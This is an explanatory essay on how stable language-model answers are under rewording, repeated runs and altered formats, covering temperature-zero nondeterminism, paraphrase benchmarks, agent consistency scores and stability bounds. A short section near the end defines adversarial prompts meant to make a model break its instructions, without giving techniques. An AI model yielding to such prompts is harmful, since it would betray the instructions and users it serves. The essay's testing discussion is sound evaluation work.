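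That judgement can be wrong. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, had a language model replace words with synonyms in multiple-choice questions. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities". Only the original phrase is the name of the theory, so a student who knew the theory might hesitate too.

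*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used stricter checks. The researchers discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original, then used a language model and a second program to reject any that asked for something else. When people reviewed about 1,250 pairs, agreement was between 92 and 98 per cent. Even a few bad paraphrases can matter, because one is enough to make a whole set look inconsistent. If 4 per cent are bad and each question has five paraphrases, about 18 per cent of the sets contain at least one bad paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis with several judges, and their conclusions did not change.

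Comparing answers raises the same problem. "He was born in Queens, New York" and "He was born in New York City" are different texts, but both can be true of the same person. Faghih and colleagues therefore reduced each answer to a label. They compared the final numbers for mathematics, treating 0.25 and 1/4 as equal, and labeled answers to factual questions "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". The factual labels hide some instability because two different wrong answers get the same label.

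### Why the same prompt can get different answers

A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token. Most software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, and at temperature zero the software always picks the most likely one.

Sampling variation can be large even in current models. In *More Reader Data or a Better Teacher?* (2026), seven models released by October 2026 each ranked the sentences of web pages by importance, twice per page. The median correlation between a model's two rankings ranged from 0.70 to 0.97 across models, where 1 means identical rankings.

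At temperature zero, a model's answers to the same prompt should be identical, but often they are not. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces this mainly to servers processing many users' prompts together, in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects the order in which the program adds numbers, and therefore the rounding errors. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in the sums can change which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice.

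In the lab's experiment, a Qwen model with 235 billion weights received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. In a separate speed test, the rewritten version took 42 seconds instead of 26.

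*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that numerical differences hardly affected tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significantly affected those between 0.2 and 0.8. The size of the variation was similar across models, so it probably does not explain much of the difference between their test scores.

Variation between runs can look like sensitivity to wording. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 90 per cent of runs, whatever the wording. If a tester runs the original and one paraphrase once each, exactly one answer will be right in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent of cases. Testers should therefore run each wording several times and compare the disagreement between wordings with the disagreement between repeats of the same wording. A perfectly repeatable model can still be unstable, since it may always give one answer to the original and another to the paraphrase.

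### How sensitive are models to wording?

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, studied prompt changes that should not matter. Their grammar for prompt formats treats two formats as equivalent if they differ only in things like separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. For each of 53 tasks, they sampled ten equivalent formats and measured the spread, the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and in one case, with LLaMA-2-13B, it reached 76. When the 13-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of LLaMA-2 differed in accuracy by at least 2 points under one format, another format reversed their order by at least 2 points about 14 per cent of the time.

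Those models are now several generations old. Kostić and colleagues tested 23 newer ones, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on three sets of questions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average, and changing sentence structure lowered it by 1.64. Larger models did not lose less accuracy, and GPT-OSS-120b, the most accurate on the original questions, fell by 9.7 points.

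Part of the drop on MMLU may come from edits that renamed theories like Maslow's. On SQuAD, where the model must copy its answer from a passage, the researchers did not change the answer, and GPT-OSS-120b lost only 4.4 points. The two tasks differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. The effect of sentence structure is easier to interpret because those edits moved words without replacing them.

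Average accuracy can hide most of the instability. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, the newest from 2025, on factual and mathematical questions at temperature zero. They compared the label for each original question with the most common label across all its wordings. For GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions, the label changed for 16.5 per cent of the questions, but accuracy by majority vote differed from the original accuracy by only 0.5 points because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. In 30.8 per cent of the sets of wordings, at least two wordings got different labels. Across all models and datasets, this happened in up to 47 per cent of sets.

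They also propose measuring the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one wording and the share it answers correctly in every wording. The gap between these shares shows how much of what the model can do depends on phrasing. Part of the gap may come from variation between runs, since temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers.

Taking the majority answer across different wordings of a question recovers some of the accuracy lost to rewording. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 answered 94.0 per cent of the original questions correctly. Its accuracy averaged 89.7 per cent across wordings, but the majority answer was right 93.6 per cent of the time. This method resembles randomized smoothing, but no theorem guarantees how far the input can move without changing the answer, because there is no measure of distance between wordings.

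By contrast, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that frontier models kept an accuracy of 97 to 99 per cent on the American law school admission test whether they were given no extra instructions, an expert role or a prescribed format. These conditions changed the text around the question, which is a milder test than rewording the question itself. But such high accuracy limits how many answers could change unnoticed. If a model is right on at least 97 per cent of questions under each of two conditions, at most 6 per cent can switch between right and wrong.

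### Agents and everyday questions

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by searching the web or changing a booking. Each result becomes part of its next input, so an early difference can change everything that follows. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures "consistency" (variation between repeated runs) separately from "robustness" (sensitivity to changed conditions). Its robustness measure includes sensitivity to rewording, which would fall under stability in EASA's terms.

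They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, rewrote its instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent, and changed details such as date formats. For a task with success rate p over the repeats, the consistency score is

(2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the model succeeds on all five attempts, 0.36 if it succeeds on four, and 0.04 if it succeeds on three. A task also scores 1 if the model fails all five, so the score measures only repeatability.

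Consistency was low for all the models and had improved little over the two years, although accuracy had risen a lot. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Most models handled failing tools and altered formats well, but sensitivity to reworded instructions varied widely between models, and the newest ones were only modestly better.

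The score for rewording may be too high. It is the average accuracy on the paraphrases divided by the average accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An agent that solved 13 of the 26 customer-service tasks with the original instructions and only the other 13 with the paraphrases would get a perfect score.

The newest models still show a gap between being right once and being right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, some with images and some as text alone, such as naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four closely related tasks. The five best models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries, but they were right on every repeated try and variant in an average of 85.8 per cent of families (range 80.5 to 92.4). The gap between succeeding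 at least once and succeeding every time was 7.6 points for the most reliable of the 18 models and 80.1 for the least reliable.

Chance alone could produce much of the gap for the best models. If a model succeeds on 97 per cent of tries, four independent tries will all succeed only 88.5 per cent of the time. The strict score combines repeats and variants, so it does not show which caused a failure. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the failure rates are probably higher than for everyday questions. Images caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers. According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, frontier models made significant progress on these questions in the six months before the release.

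### When the answer has to change

Changing a single word can abruptly change the correct answer, just as the flow through the relief valve jumps at 10 bar. A model that ignored the word "not" would look very stable if every edit in the test preserved the correct answer. A useful test therefore also includes edits that change it.

| Edit | Before | After | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error | Which valves are open? | Which vavles are open? | Same answer |
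| Double negation | Which valves are open? | Which valves are not closed? | Same answer |
| Negation | Which valves are open? | Which valves are not open? | The other valves |
| Role reversal | Which tank feeds pump 2? | Which tank does pump 2 feed? | Usually a different tank |
| Reordered options | (A) open, (B) closed | (A) closed, (B) open | Same option, different letter |
| Changed scope | Which old valves and pumps are open? | Which pumps and old valves are open? | Depends on whether "old" also described the pumps |

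The second and third edits both add "not", so a model cannot pass by reacting to that word alone. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) sorts edits similarly and has a separate group for ambiguous ones, which include changes of scope and punctuation. Testers should either leave these out of the pass rate or have several people decide the correct answer.

Edits that preserve a question's meaning and edits that change it need separate scores. Suppose a model ignores "not" and gives the same answer after 100 rewordings and 100 negations. That is the desired behavior for every rewording and a failure for every negation. Testers can score the rewordings without knowing the right answers, but they need the right answer to each negated question, because a model can change its answer and still be wrong.

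How much answers should vary also depends on the task. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares models with the people they are meant to imitate in surveys. On a set of questions about values, people gave the same answer across paraphrases about 85 per cent of the time, while eight of the nine models always did. Reversing the order of the options on a question about attention to politics lowered the share of people who chose one answer by about 4.4 percentage points. A model that stands in for survey respondents should reproduce this variation, but one that reads pressure limits from a manual should not.

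### Adversarial prompts

An adversarial prompt is text written to make a model break its instructions or give a harmful answer. Adversarial prompts are mainly a robustness problem. They often add content that changes the meaning of the input, so a test cannot use the model's answer to an earlier prompt as the comparison and must specify what the model should do. If the attacker only searches harmless paraphrases for one that produces a wrong answer, the failure is also one of stability, as it is when a small adversarial change to an image produces a wrong answer.

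The measurements above are poor evidence of robustness to attacks. Sclar and colleagues considered only formats that an ordinary user might choose, and Rabanser and colleagues left attacks out of their study. A model that passes such tests may still fail on some other wording, just as an image classifier that withstands random noise may still fail on a perturbation chosen to fool it.

### Can anyone state a stability bound?

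*Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to the δ–ε formula. It defines a neighbourhood of texts around a prompt x and a probability distribution over the edited prompts x′ in it. The model's sensitivity is then

S(x) = average of D(p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x′)) over x′

Here p(· | x) is the model's distribution over possible answers, and D measures how much two distributions differ. The paper also defines a worst-case version, which replaces the average with the largest difference in the neighbourhood.

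The engineer has to specify the neighbourhood, which is the hardest part of applying the definition. In the paper, an edit preserves meaning if it barely changes the probabilities of the possible interpretations, which depends on the edit and not on the model. An engineer can look up an altimeter's accuracy on its data sheet, but nobody can look up these probabilities. Nobody can list every paraphrase in ordinary language either, so the worst case can't be determined.

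Formal verifiers avoid the problem by working on numbers that represent sentences, as they did with the sentence filters in the 2026 verification competition. Each proof covers a region of these numbers, so someone still has to show that the region contains the relevant rewordings and no sentences with a different meaning.

An exact bound is possible if the list of allowed prompts is finite. Suppose a maintenance program always inserts one of 1,000 fixed questions into one of 320 formats. Engineers can run all 320,000 prompts and record every change of answer. If the server also returns identical answers to identical prompts, as in the experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the result holds for every prompt on the list. Cofer suggests rounding a collision-avoidance network's inputs to a finite list, which works the same way. The result does not cover questions a mechanic types freely.

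For free text, engineers can at best state a statistical limit on how often rewording changes the answer, and that limit applies only to questions and rewordings from the same source as those they tested. Faghih and colleagues expect real users' phrasing to vary more than their checked paraphrases do, so a limit based on such paraphrases would probably be too low for a system in public use.
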